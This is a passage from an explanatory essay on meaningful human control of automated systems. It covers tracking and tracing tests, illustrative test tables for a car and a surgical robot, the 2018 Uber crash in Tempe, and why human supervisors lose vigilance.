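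Human control can prevent a weapon from doing wrong only if a person can intervene in time, and the weapon may then lose the speed that made it attractive. Eggert suspects that real-time human control may be incompatible with autonomy in weapons. If so, calling for meaningful human control amounts to calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and she thinks policymakers should directly address whether to ban them.

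This conclusion depends partly on how Eggert defines autonomy. If a weapon still counts as autonomous when a supervisor on the loop can veto its attacks, then control and autonomy can coexist, and Eggert's dilemma holds only when the supervisor doesn't have time to use the veto.

### What the control is for

Davidovic responds to these disagreements by asking what the control is for before deciding who should have it. She lists five purposes: safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic engagement, and the stability of institutions. The right place for a person may differ from one purpose to another.

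Where a person should have control over an automated decision depends on the purpose of that control. For safety, she should be wherever she prevents the most harm, which may be in deciding whether to use the system at all. For dignity, most accounts require her to be the last link in the causal chain before the harm. For responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment might do as long as it is clear, though the person probably needs to understand the system well enough to be justified in relying on it. Democratic engagement requires giving some control to the people the decisions affect.

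The fifth purpose differs from the others because the appearance of control may be enough to serve it. Davidovic imagines an automated vehicle with a human backup who makes no statistical difference to safety but reassures pedestrians. Courts might have a similar motive for keeping human judges. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Davidovic leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason to keep a human involved. Keeping a human only to reassure people comes close to what Wilson and colleagues call humanwashing, and the public may feel cheated when it learns that this was the backup's only purpose.

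### The case against human discretion

All this assumes that human control is worth having, but people are often bad at making decisions. In American bail hearings, for example, judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on records from New York City and simulated the results of letting it decide instead. They estimated that it could have cut crime, which they define to include missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have done this while reducing racial disparities.

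Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on differences in leniency among judges who see similar defendants. They also found that a model of the judges' past decisions did better than the judges. This suggests that the judges were inconsistent, and that what they saw in the courtroom, such as a defendant's appearance, misled them more than it helped them.

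Later research has found more mixed results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on bail. When judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, but the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in which some judges' cases came with an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made the decisions worse.

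So whether human discretion adds or removes errors depends on the algorithm and the judge. Defenders of judges can add that judges care about things these studies don't measure, such as whether a defendant will lose his home if he goes to jail. That is a fair point about what counts as an error, but it doesn't excuse treating two similar defendants differently.

### A hundred extra errors

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims for disability benefit a year. Software alone would get 200 of them wrong. If an official has to approve each decision, 300 come out wrong, so a claimant's risk of a wrong decision rises from 2% to 3%. The officials might, for instance, help 80 people by correcting the software's mistakes and harm 180 others by adding their own, which makes a net increase of 100 errors.

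The hope that people will notice what machines miss can't justify this, because here people miss more than they notice. That hope could justify it only if the error count were misleading, for example if the software's 200 errors were much more serious or fell mostly on people with one rare illness.

Wanting someone to blame can't justify human control either. The agency can compensate the 200 without a culprit, and it would be strange to wrong another 100 people just to have someone to blame. Reassuring the public can't justify it either, since people would hardly feel reassured if they knew the figures.

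Dignity is a more plausible reason, because it concerns all 10,000 claimants, including those who get the right decision. Some might accept an extra one-in-a-hundred risk of error to have a person consider their case. Others wouldn't, and the agency could let each of them choose. The argument from dignity works only if the officials really consider the claims. It is also much harder to defend when the errors are deaths, because someone whom a soldier kills by mistake gains very little from having been killed by a person rather than a machine.

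Role-reversibility could justify extra errors in a criminal court, at least for anyone who thinks citizens should judge one another even when machines would do it better. It applies less naturally to benefit claims. Letting people challenge decisions doesn't require the extra errors, because the agency can let the software decide first and have officials hear appeals. If the officials correct more mistakes than they add, the total number of errors will fall below 200.

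The value of control for its own sake depends on who suffers from the mistakes. A woman who manages her own savings may reasonably turn down software that would do it slightly better, because the money is hers. A driver who prefers to steer for herself can accept some extra risk to herself for the same reason, but her choice also endangers nearby cyclists, who haven't agreed to it.

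## Testing whether the system responds to human reasons

If a weapon operator presses her button whenever a light comes on, we could replace her with a wire from the light to the trigger, and the weapon would fire at the same targets. A short script could likewise replace an official who approves every decision that appears on her screen. Both people are in the loop, but nothing they know or care about affects what happens.

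They lack tracking. To test a system for tracking, we need a more exact definition, which starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control.

### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza's first requirement is that the process leading to a person's action responds to reasons, though it need not respond perfectly. Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the process must lead her to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on reasons in some. A woman who takes a third slice of cake against her better judgement still has this kind of control, because she would put the cake down if the fire alarm rang. An addict with an irresistible craving lacks it, because he would take the drug whatever reasons he had to stop.

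We ask about the alarm to learn about the process at work in the woman now, much as we ask what would happen if a vase fell to learn whether it is fragile. So it doesn't matter whether she could set off the alarm herself.

The other requirement is that the process be the person's own. For that, she has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects, and her evidence has to support both beliefs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't shift the blame for the outcome to the coin if she knew what she was doing.

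Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements to machines by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. Responsiveness to reasons becomes tracking, and ownership becomes tracing, which requires someone to understand the system and accept responsibility for it.

### Nozick's conditionals

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in a theory of knowledge. For example, you might be watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. Rain stops play while you are out of the room, and the BBC shows last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Later the rain stops and he does win. Your belief is true and well grounded, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if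 he had lost.

Nozick holds that a person knows something only if she meets four conditions:

1. It is true.
2. She believes it.
3. If it were not true, she would not believe it.
4. If it were true, she would believe it.

The tennis viewer fails the third condition. The last two conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so one correct answer can't show that anybody meets them. For example, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives a correct reading whenever the room is at 20 degrees.

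Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these conditionals to machines. If a system tells a soldier whether there are children at a target, it tracks that fact only if both of these are true:

- If there were no children there, the system would not report any.
- If there were children there, the system would report them.

A perfect detector of children is no help if the weapon attached to it fires anyway. The system must therefore respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts, which adds another conditional:

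- If the relevant people's reasons were different, the system's behaviour would change to match.

They also require that the system respond "demonstrably and verifiably", so a system that responds well doesn't meet their condition if nobody can show that it does.

### Wolves in the snow

In their best-known illustration, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a program to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. They used only 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the program answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

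To track wolves, the program would have to meet three conditions:

1. When someone shows it a wolf, it answers "wolf".
2. If someone showed it a husky, in any of a wide range of surroundings, it would not answer "wolf".
3. If someone showed it a wolf, in any of a wide range of surroundings, it would answer "wolf".

The program gives the right answer for a photo of a wolf in snow, so it can appear to work. But it fails the second condition when the photo shows a husky in snow, and the third when it shows a wolf on grass.

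Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell the story as if the program had picked up an accidental pattern and never made a mistake. The researchers showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. The researchers then showed the same photos again, marking the parts of each that had most influenced the answer. This time only three students trusted the program, and 25 mentioned snow.

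The clues that a real system relies on may be much harder to describe than snow. The same paper contains a less artificial example, in which the researchers trained a program on old internet discussion groups to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of further messages from the same groups, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects, which is not much better than guessing. The messages contained clues that web pages lack, such as authors' names. A second version, trained without many of those clues, scored 88.6% on the discussion groups and 69% on the web pages, so anyone who chose between the two by their scores on the discussion groups would have picked the one that did worse on web pages.

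### Turning tracking into a procedure

There is no agreed way to test a system for tracking. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, observes that practical uses of the idea seem to diverge and proposes shared principles to align them. But the definition of tracking suggests what a tester has to do.

1. **Name the people whose reasons count.** Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human. They could be designers or lawmakers as well as users. For a car, they include the driver, the people around it, and the authority that makes the traffic rules.

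2. **Name the reasons.** A car should follow every traffic rule and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. It doesn't need to respond to the laws of war.

3. **Vary the facts and the reasons, one at a time.** The tester should decide beforehand whether each change ought to alter what the system does. Some changes should make no difference, as snow should have made none to the wolves.

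4. **Set a threshold.** No system responds correctly every time, and one that works by probabilities can still pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a robot in a hospital should respond better to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

5. **Restrict the environment where the system fails.** If nobody can make it respond properly to some situation, people may be able to keep it out of that situation.

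The table below applies these steps to a partly automated car. The car and all the figures are invented. In the starting case, the car is in automated mode on a dry road in daylight, the lane ahead is empty, and the driver is watching. The testers then make one change at a time and simulate each situation 10,000 times.

| What the testers change | What the car should do | Correct runs needed | Correct runs | Result |
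|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark lorry blocks the lane | Stop | 9,999 | 9,999 | Pass |
| A white lorry blocks the lane, against a bright sky | Stop | 9,999 | 9,640 | Fail |
| A plastic bag blows across the lane | Carry on without braking hard | 9,900 | 9,930 | Pass |
| A slow cyclist is ahead, with no room to pass her | Wait behind her | 9,999 | 9,710 | Fail |
| The driver asks for a gentler ride because her passenger feels sick | Take bends more slowly | 9,900 | 9,990 | Pass |
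| The driver looks away and doesn't respond to a warning | Slow down and stop somewhere safe | 9,990 | 0 | Fail |

The two lorries differ only in how they look, which gives nobody a reason to want the car to hit a white one. The plastic bag tests whether the car stops for everything, since such a car would pass both lorry tests. The request for a gentler ride changes the driver's reasons but not the road.

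Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides tracking into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them against each other, and acting on the result. This division helps to locate a fault. The car never identified the white lorry as something to stop for. It may have identified the cyclist but given her safety too little weight against the time saved by passing.

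The remedies differ too. The carmaker could deal with the cyclist by letting the automated mode run only on motorways, where the law bans bicycles. That wouldn't help with the white lorry, since motorways have plenty of lorries and bright skies, so the car needs better sensors or it shouldn't drive itself there. The restriction also wouldn't help with the inattentive driver, who may look away on any kind of road. Testers should check the restriction too, by confirming that the automated mode won't switch on in a city street and that the car hands control back to the driver safely when the motorway ends.

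The thresholds are the most disputable part of the table. They are lower for the bag and the bends because mistakes there usually matter less, but we can't determine by testing whether 9,999 is high enough for cyclists. This is the same disagreement about acceptable risk that arose over responsibility gaps, and carmakers shouldn't settle it alone.

### Proximal and distal reasons

The invented car brakes when the driver presses the brake pedal, and she can steer it by taking the wheel. But when she looks away, it continues at full speed, even though she would rather stop than crash.

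Veluwenkamp describes a scale that the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio devised for cases like this. It orders reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. Several reasons can explain why a car steers right: its driver intends to leave the motorway, she is going home, and she wants an early night so that she can do her job well tomorrow. Proximal reasons are close to the act, and they tend to be simple and to come just before it. Distal reasons are further away and include plans, such as arriving safely. Traffic laws are more distal still and reflect the reasons of a whole society.

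Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the fatal 2016 crash with the white lorry. If the driver had braked in time, the car would have stopped, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But he also intended to reach his destination alive, and the car could not respond to that intention because it didn't detect the lorry. It also couldn't detect that he wasn't going to intervene, so it didn't slow down and pull over.

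More automation can therefore give a driver more control. A car that monitors its driver and stops when she falls asleep is more automated than one that doesn't, and it serves her plans better.

When reasons at different distances conflict, designers might choose among several policies. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple one, in which the car responds to the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, a woman who distrusts automation steers her own car through fog, and the car takes over only to swerve around a wreck she hasn't seen. In another, a tired man tries to drive past an accident. The car disconnects his pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because he has a duty to rescue the victims.

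Many people would refuse to buy the second man's car. But the rule has a problem even for those who don't mind being overruled. Suppose a driver brakes hard because she sees a child whom the car's sensors have missed. Braking conflicts with her plan to be home by nine, which is the more distal reason, so the rule seems to require the car to keep going. A defender of the rule could rightly reply that she also has a distal reason to brake, which is not to hurt anyone. But the car hasn't detected the child and can't tell why she is braking. Her braking may be the only evidence it gets of what she really cares about, so designers should be reluctant to let the car override it.

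### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

Veluwenkamp thinks writers on tracking have confused two things we call reasons. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that move someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. This distinction is independent of the one between proximal and distal reasons, because people can be wrong about their long-term plans as easily as about their next move.

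He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. An addict acts on a motivating reason every time he takes the drug, since he wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. But he lacks control because he can't respond to the facts that favour stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, the addict would count as having control, and the theory that tracking came from would no longer support it.

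But a test that considered only normative reasons could leave people out altogether. A car that always did what there was most reason to do, and ignored what anyone asked, would pass the test, but its passengers would hardly say they controlled it. Veluwenkamp can answer that tracing still requires someone to understand the car and answer for it, though that wouldn't let anyone steer it.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues conversely that a system can fail the tracking condition and still be under human control. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep an office at whatever temperature feels like 72°F to its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting that day, and the cold may make him ill. The thermostat has missed a moral reason to keep the room warm, but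 Wood maintains that it was still under its owner's control and that the owner simply forgot about his visitor.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the system includes the owner as well as the thermostat, and that together they failed to respond. This saves the definition, but it implies that people lose control of their tools whenever they use them thoughtlessly, which isn't what we normally mean by control. It seems better to test separately whether the thermostat responded to what its owner wanted, which it did, and whether the outcome reflected what he had reason to want, which it didn't. If a system fails the first test, somebody should fix the machine. If it fails only the second, the instructions may be at fault, and a reminder about visitors could be enough.

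### Whether tracking shows who is responsible

Some defenders of tracking also hope that it will tell us whom to hold responsible. If a truck responds fully to its driver's intentions, they reason, the driver is fully responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp argues that this can't work on every moral theory:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
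2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking can't play that part.

An agent-neutral reason is one that doesn't depend on who you are. If you should visit your mother because she is your mother, your reason is agent-relative, and a stranger doesn't share it. If you should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, anyone who could produce as much happiness by visiting her has the same reason. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On their view, the driver and the engineer have the same reason not to hit a cyclist, so a car that responds to that reason isn't responding to either of them in particular.

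Veluwenkamp sees three ways to avoid this problem. Defenders of tracking could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out some widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person's mind, but then they would need other support for the account. Veluwenkamp recommends the third option, which is to give up the second premise and use tracing to determine who is responsible.

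His recommendation makes sense even for people who reject utilitarianism. Nearly everyone involved with a car has much the same reason not to hit a cyclist, whichever moral theory is correct, so examining which reasons the car responds to will seldom identify a particular person. Tracking can still show that the car is dangerous before it hits anyone, which is what someone deciding whether to allow it on the road most needs to know.

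### When reasons don't settle the answer

The table has a column for what the car should do, which assumes there is a right answer. Kozlovski points out that reasons, once weighed, may not favour any single action, and he thinks the account of tracking has neglected this. Suppose one route home is quicker and another passes a beach that the passengers would enjoy. There may be no fact about which route is better, and they may not be exactly equal either.

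When human reasons leave more than one answer open, a tester can accept any answer within a reasonable range. But if a machine always takes the quicker route because its programmers had to specify some rule, the programmers have made a choice that the reasons left open. If that choice matters to the people it affects, there is a good case for asking them.

### What else "meaningful human control" could mean

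Even a perfect test for tracking would cover only part of what people want when they ask for meaningful human control. Wood notes that each word of the phrase can be analysed separately, and the philosopher Scott Robbins did so in 2023.

"Meaningful" might describe the human, in which case a trained radiologist, not a passer-by, should check software that reads X-rays. It might describe the control, so that a driver who needs ten seconds to grasp a situation lacks meaningful control if she has only one. Or it might refer to what is meaningful in life, such as what counts as beautiful or good, which Robbins thinks people should decide for themselves. "Human" could mean the designer, the operator, the government or the person whom a decision affects. They might also want control over different things, from the training data to where people may use the system.

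Robbins reads the tracking condition as a demand for a human-like style of control. He is right that a machine that responded to moral reasons by itself could meet this condition without anyone taking part in its individual decisions. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require tracing, so they would say such a machine was under human control only if somebody understood it and took responsibility for it.

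His point about people affected by automated systems is harder to answer. When Robbins cycles through a city, he looks drivers in the eye to check that they have seen him, and he changes course if they haven't. He can't check this way with an automated car. Even if the car responded perfectly to its driver, the traffic laws and Robbins's interest in staying alive, he would still have lost some control over his own journey. A tester could detect this loss only by counting his wish to know what the car will do as one of the relevant reasons, and adding a row to check whether the car signals to cyclists that it has detected them.

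### Passing the test with a bad purpose

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can meet the tracking condition while doing wrong, even though the definition of tracking mentions moral reasons. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what she wants, in line with her reasons, and responds to the features of the battlefield that matter to her plan.

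Control makes a system respond to people's purposes, including terrible ones. We can blame the commander for the attack because she directed it, and saying the weapon was out of control would offer her an excuse.

The same is true of the short-video feed. Suppose the company decides it wants users to buy things as well as keep watching, and within a day the feed is full of shopping videos. The feed tracks the company's reasons very well, but it may not track the reasons of a user who wants to be asleep by midnight. The test will reveal this only if somebody puts her on the list of people whose reasons count. If the company draws up the list, it has an obvious motive to leave her off.

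## Testing whether someone understands the system and answers for it

The company that runs the short-video feed might pass a tracking test it had set for itself even if nobody who worked there considered users' lost sleep their problem. Tracking concerns how a system behaves, while tracing, the other condition for meaningful human control, concerns the people behind it.

### From the drunk driver to many makers and users

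Philosophers trace a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. Responsibility can also trace back to someone else. If a stranger had secretly drugged the driver's tea, we would blame the stranger for the crash.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention a well-known case in which a captain orders Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death back to the captain, because he created the choice Jim faces. Designers of automated systems rarely intend such harm, but they also decide what options other people will have.

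The drunk driver is a simple case because the man who drank also drove. An automated system has many makers and users, and a machine carries out some of the steps between their decisions and the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that at least one person who helps to design or use the system meets both parts of a condition:

1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
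2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame her for those effects, given her role.

They describe a typical failure, in which the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, since they assume commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders know those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. The organisation as a whole has all the understanding the condition requires, but no single person both understands the weapon and recognises their responsibility for its use. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even if nobody intends to misuse it.

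Tracing requires a single person who understands the system and answers for it, because it is supposed to prevent harm as well as identify someone to blame afterwards. The programmers could warn people about the weapon but see no need to, and the commanders would want to hold it back but don't know that they should. Someone who knew about the danger and considered it her responsibility would probably act.

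### A grid of people

A tester can look for this failure by listing the people involved and checking each against both parts of the condition. For example, Calvert reports that surgical robots usually copy the movements of a surgeon's hands. A surgeon using such a robot probably meets both parts. Calvert also describes a scale of autonomy on which more advanced robots would determine how to carry out a task while a surgeon supervises.

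Suppose a hospital buys the more advanced kind of robot, which plans and sews its own stitches. In the manufacturer's tests, it sometimes pulled the stitches too tight on the thin skin of elderly patients. The robot and the people in this table are invented.

| Person | Does she understand what the robot can do and the harm it may cause? | Does she understand that others may hold her to account for it? | Both parts? |
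|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Yes, because she ran the tests on thin skin | No, because she thinks the surgeon decides when to use the robot | No |
| Hospital purchasing manager | No, because she saw only a demonstration on young skin | Only for the price | No |
| Surgeon | No, because she thinks the robot can stitch any skin | Yes, because she is in charge of the operation | No |
| Ward nurse | Partly, because she has noticed torn stitches in older patients | No, because nobody has asked her to report them | No |

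The table shows that at least one person understands the system and at least one answers for it, but nobody does both. The easiest remedy is probably to show the surgeon the test results. The manufacturer could also make the engineer responsible for approving each release, with the power to delay it.

The words "in a position to understand" could make the test too easy to pass. If page 212 of the manual mentions "reduced performance on fragile tissue", the manufacturer may claim that the surgeon was in a position to understand the problem. A tester should ask whether a surgeon with an ordinary workload would learn about it. The tester could describe several patients to such a surgeon, ask what the robot would do with each, and compare her answers with the robot's test results.

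It is harder to test whether someone answers for the system than whether she understands it. A signed job description shows that her employer told her she was responsible, but not that she took it seriously. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a worry that people who rely on computers for their decisions come to feel less responsible for the results. If so, a commander may have a strict legal duty to answer for a weapon and still not see its actions as her own. A tester would probably learn more by asking her when she last refused to use it, and why, than by reading the paperwork.

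Calvert and his colleagues published a method in 2024 for quantifying tracing in automated cars. It scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The scores could help compare two car designs, but they would mislead if a high score for the engineer's knowledge could offset a low score for the driver's.

### Checking beforehand

If the surgeon discovers during an operation that she can't stop the robot, it is too late for her to do much about it. Whether we should blame her depends partly on what she did earlier.

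Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem in aviation, where collision avoidance systems make modern airliners swerve away from nearby aircraft. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, for example when the other plane's pilot is clearly ignoring their own system. In earlier work, van den Hoven argued that a pilot has a duty to find out before she flies whether the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do, or to have someone check for her. If she could have checked and didn't, and the system then prevents her from avoiding a collision, her responsibility traces back to the missed check, much as the drunk driver's does to his first drink.

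Van den Hoven calls this a meta-task responsibility, because it is a duty to make sure one can carry out one's other duties. Everyone who uses or helps deploy an automated system has this responsibility. But a pilot can't inspect the software line by line and has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed her, the responsibility may lie with that person instead.

Designers therefore have a matching duty not to make the check impossible or unreasonably difficult. The driver of a partly automated car can easily find out whether the brake pedal overrides the software, but she can't safely test whether the cameras can tell a white lorry from a bright sky, because she would have to drive towards the lorry. The manufacturer has to tell her whether they can, and tell her again if an update changes this.

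Employees may be able to check a system but not act on what they find. A nurse who learns that a robot is unsafe may have no power to take it out of use. Her duty is then to report the problem, and it would be unfair to blame her as if she could have switched the robot off.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with experimental software that did all the driving. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

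The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software changed its classification of her several times, labelling her first a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle. With each change, it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second without braking hard, because the company worried that the car would brake violently for false alarms. The software did not alert the driver when this pause began. By the time the pause ended, it was too late to avoid Herzberg, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

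The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

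Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. Records showed that her personal phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively, and doing too little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona had not overseen the testing adequately.

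Uber had reason to expect inattention from its drivers. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but Uber seldom checked the recordings. Its checks, made between April 2017 and February 2018, caught 18 drivers breaking its rules on phone use. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber's test division had no manager whose only job was safety.

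The case is awkward for the tracing condition because Vasquez may have met it. She had completed a three-week training course that covered the software's limitations, and the NTSB found that her knowledge of the system played no part in the crash. She also had every reason to know that people would blame her if she watched television and the car hit someone. So a company might satisfy the condition, read literally, by training one person and putting her in the driver's seat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that designers must also find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do what the design expects of them. That is a good reply, but it adds a requirement to the two-part test, because a person can fully understand a system and still be unable to watch it attentively for hours.

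### Who took the blame

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber criminally, and the company soon settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had only one job, which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers told the judge that the television show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at work messages on another phone. They argued that Uber shared the blame, and that a crash was inevitable once the company had put her in the car without a second employee.

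Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that after accidents with automated systems, the nearest human operator often takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. MIT Technology Review applied Elish's idea to the Tempe crash and noted that headlines at first pointed to Uber but that the story shifted within days.

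One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them because it stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

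Vasquez had more control than those operators did. The road was lit, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds, so she only had to look up. It was fair to blame her, but other people also made the crash more likely. They removed the second employee, programmed the pause before braking, and failed to check the recordings, and none of them went to court. The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore explains who escaped blame in Tempe better than why Vasquez was blamed.

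A tester can also apply the idea before anything goes wrong, by asking whom the public would blame for an accident and then listing what that person could change. Vasquez, for example, could brake, but she could hardly have changed how the software responded to an emergency.

### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for:

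1. **Explicit moral limits.** Carmakers already specify the conditions in which their software can drive, such as certain roads and weather. The designers of any system should also specify where it ought to operate, given the values at stake, and should keep it within those limits.
2. **Compatible pictures of the situation.** People and software need accurate models of the task and of each other's abilities. It is dangerous if a driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats her as being in control.
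3. **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who can overrule a hiring program, but only signs what it recommends, has authority without the ability to use it well.
4. **Links between human decisions and what the machine does.** People who make morally important decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for them. Afterwards, others should be able to identify the decisions that led to any outcome.

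The third property addresses the problem for tracing seen in Tempe, where training someone and putting her in the driver's seat didn't give her authority to match the blame. The fourth requires records that other people can inspect, which makes it stricter than the original condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. They consider all four necessary but not sufficient, and they treat each as a matter of degree, where how much is enough depends on the case.

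Of these properties, limits on where a system operates are the easiest for an outsider to check, because she can try to switch it on somewhere it shouldn't work. Uber's software would have passed this test, since it ran only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. Whether those were the right limits is a moral question, but the outsider can at least see which risks they still allowed. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, yet Uber tested on those roads, at up to 45 mph and at night, with software that predicted such crossings badly.

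She can check only half of the second property without the developer's help. She can ask drivers what they expect the car to do, but she can't see how the software represents the drivers or anyone else. The NTSB learned how the software had classified Herzberg because Uber gave it the data.

An outsider testing for the third property can usually tell what authority someone has from the controls and the staff rules. She can measure ability by watching people at work, if the company lets her in. Staff may not want to admit that they would get into trouble for stopping the machine too often, so she should interview them without their managers present.

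Checking the fourth property depends most on the developer's word, because the developer decides which records to keep. Uber's data showed what the car was doing to within a fraction of a second. But Uber couldn't show how often its managers had checked on drivers, because it had kept records only when they found a violation. Even a complete log would show only that someone had made a decision, not whether she understood at the time that she was responsible for it.

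Regulators can require better records, but they asked for very little before the crash. The federal government invited developers to submit safety assessments of their own systems, but these were voluntary and needed no approval. Uber published its first in November 2018, nearly eight months after Herzberg died. The NTSB recommended that the government require these assessments and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and have experts review it before allowing tests on public roads.

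## Testing whether the person in charge can exercise control

Rafaela Vasquez knew what her car couldn't do and that her job was to watch the road, but she looked away. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, so testers have to check whether the person in charge can supervise the system, even if she understands it and is accountable for it.

### Why people stop supervising well

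In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over the routine work. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people with whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operator has little to do on an ordinary day, but has to take over in the situations the computer can't handle.

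An operator may not be paying attention when she needs to intervene. Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance as showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm could monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

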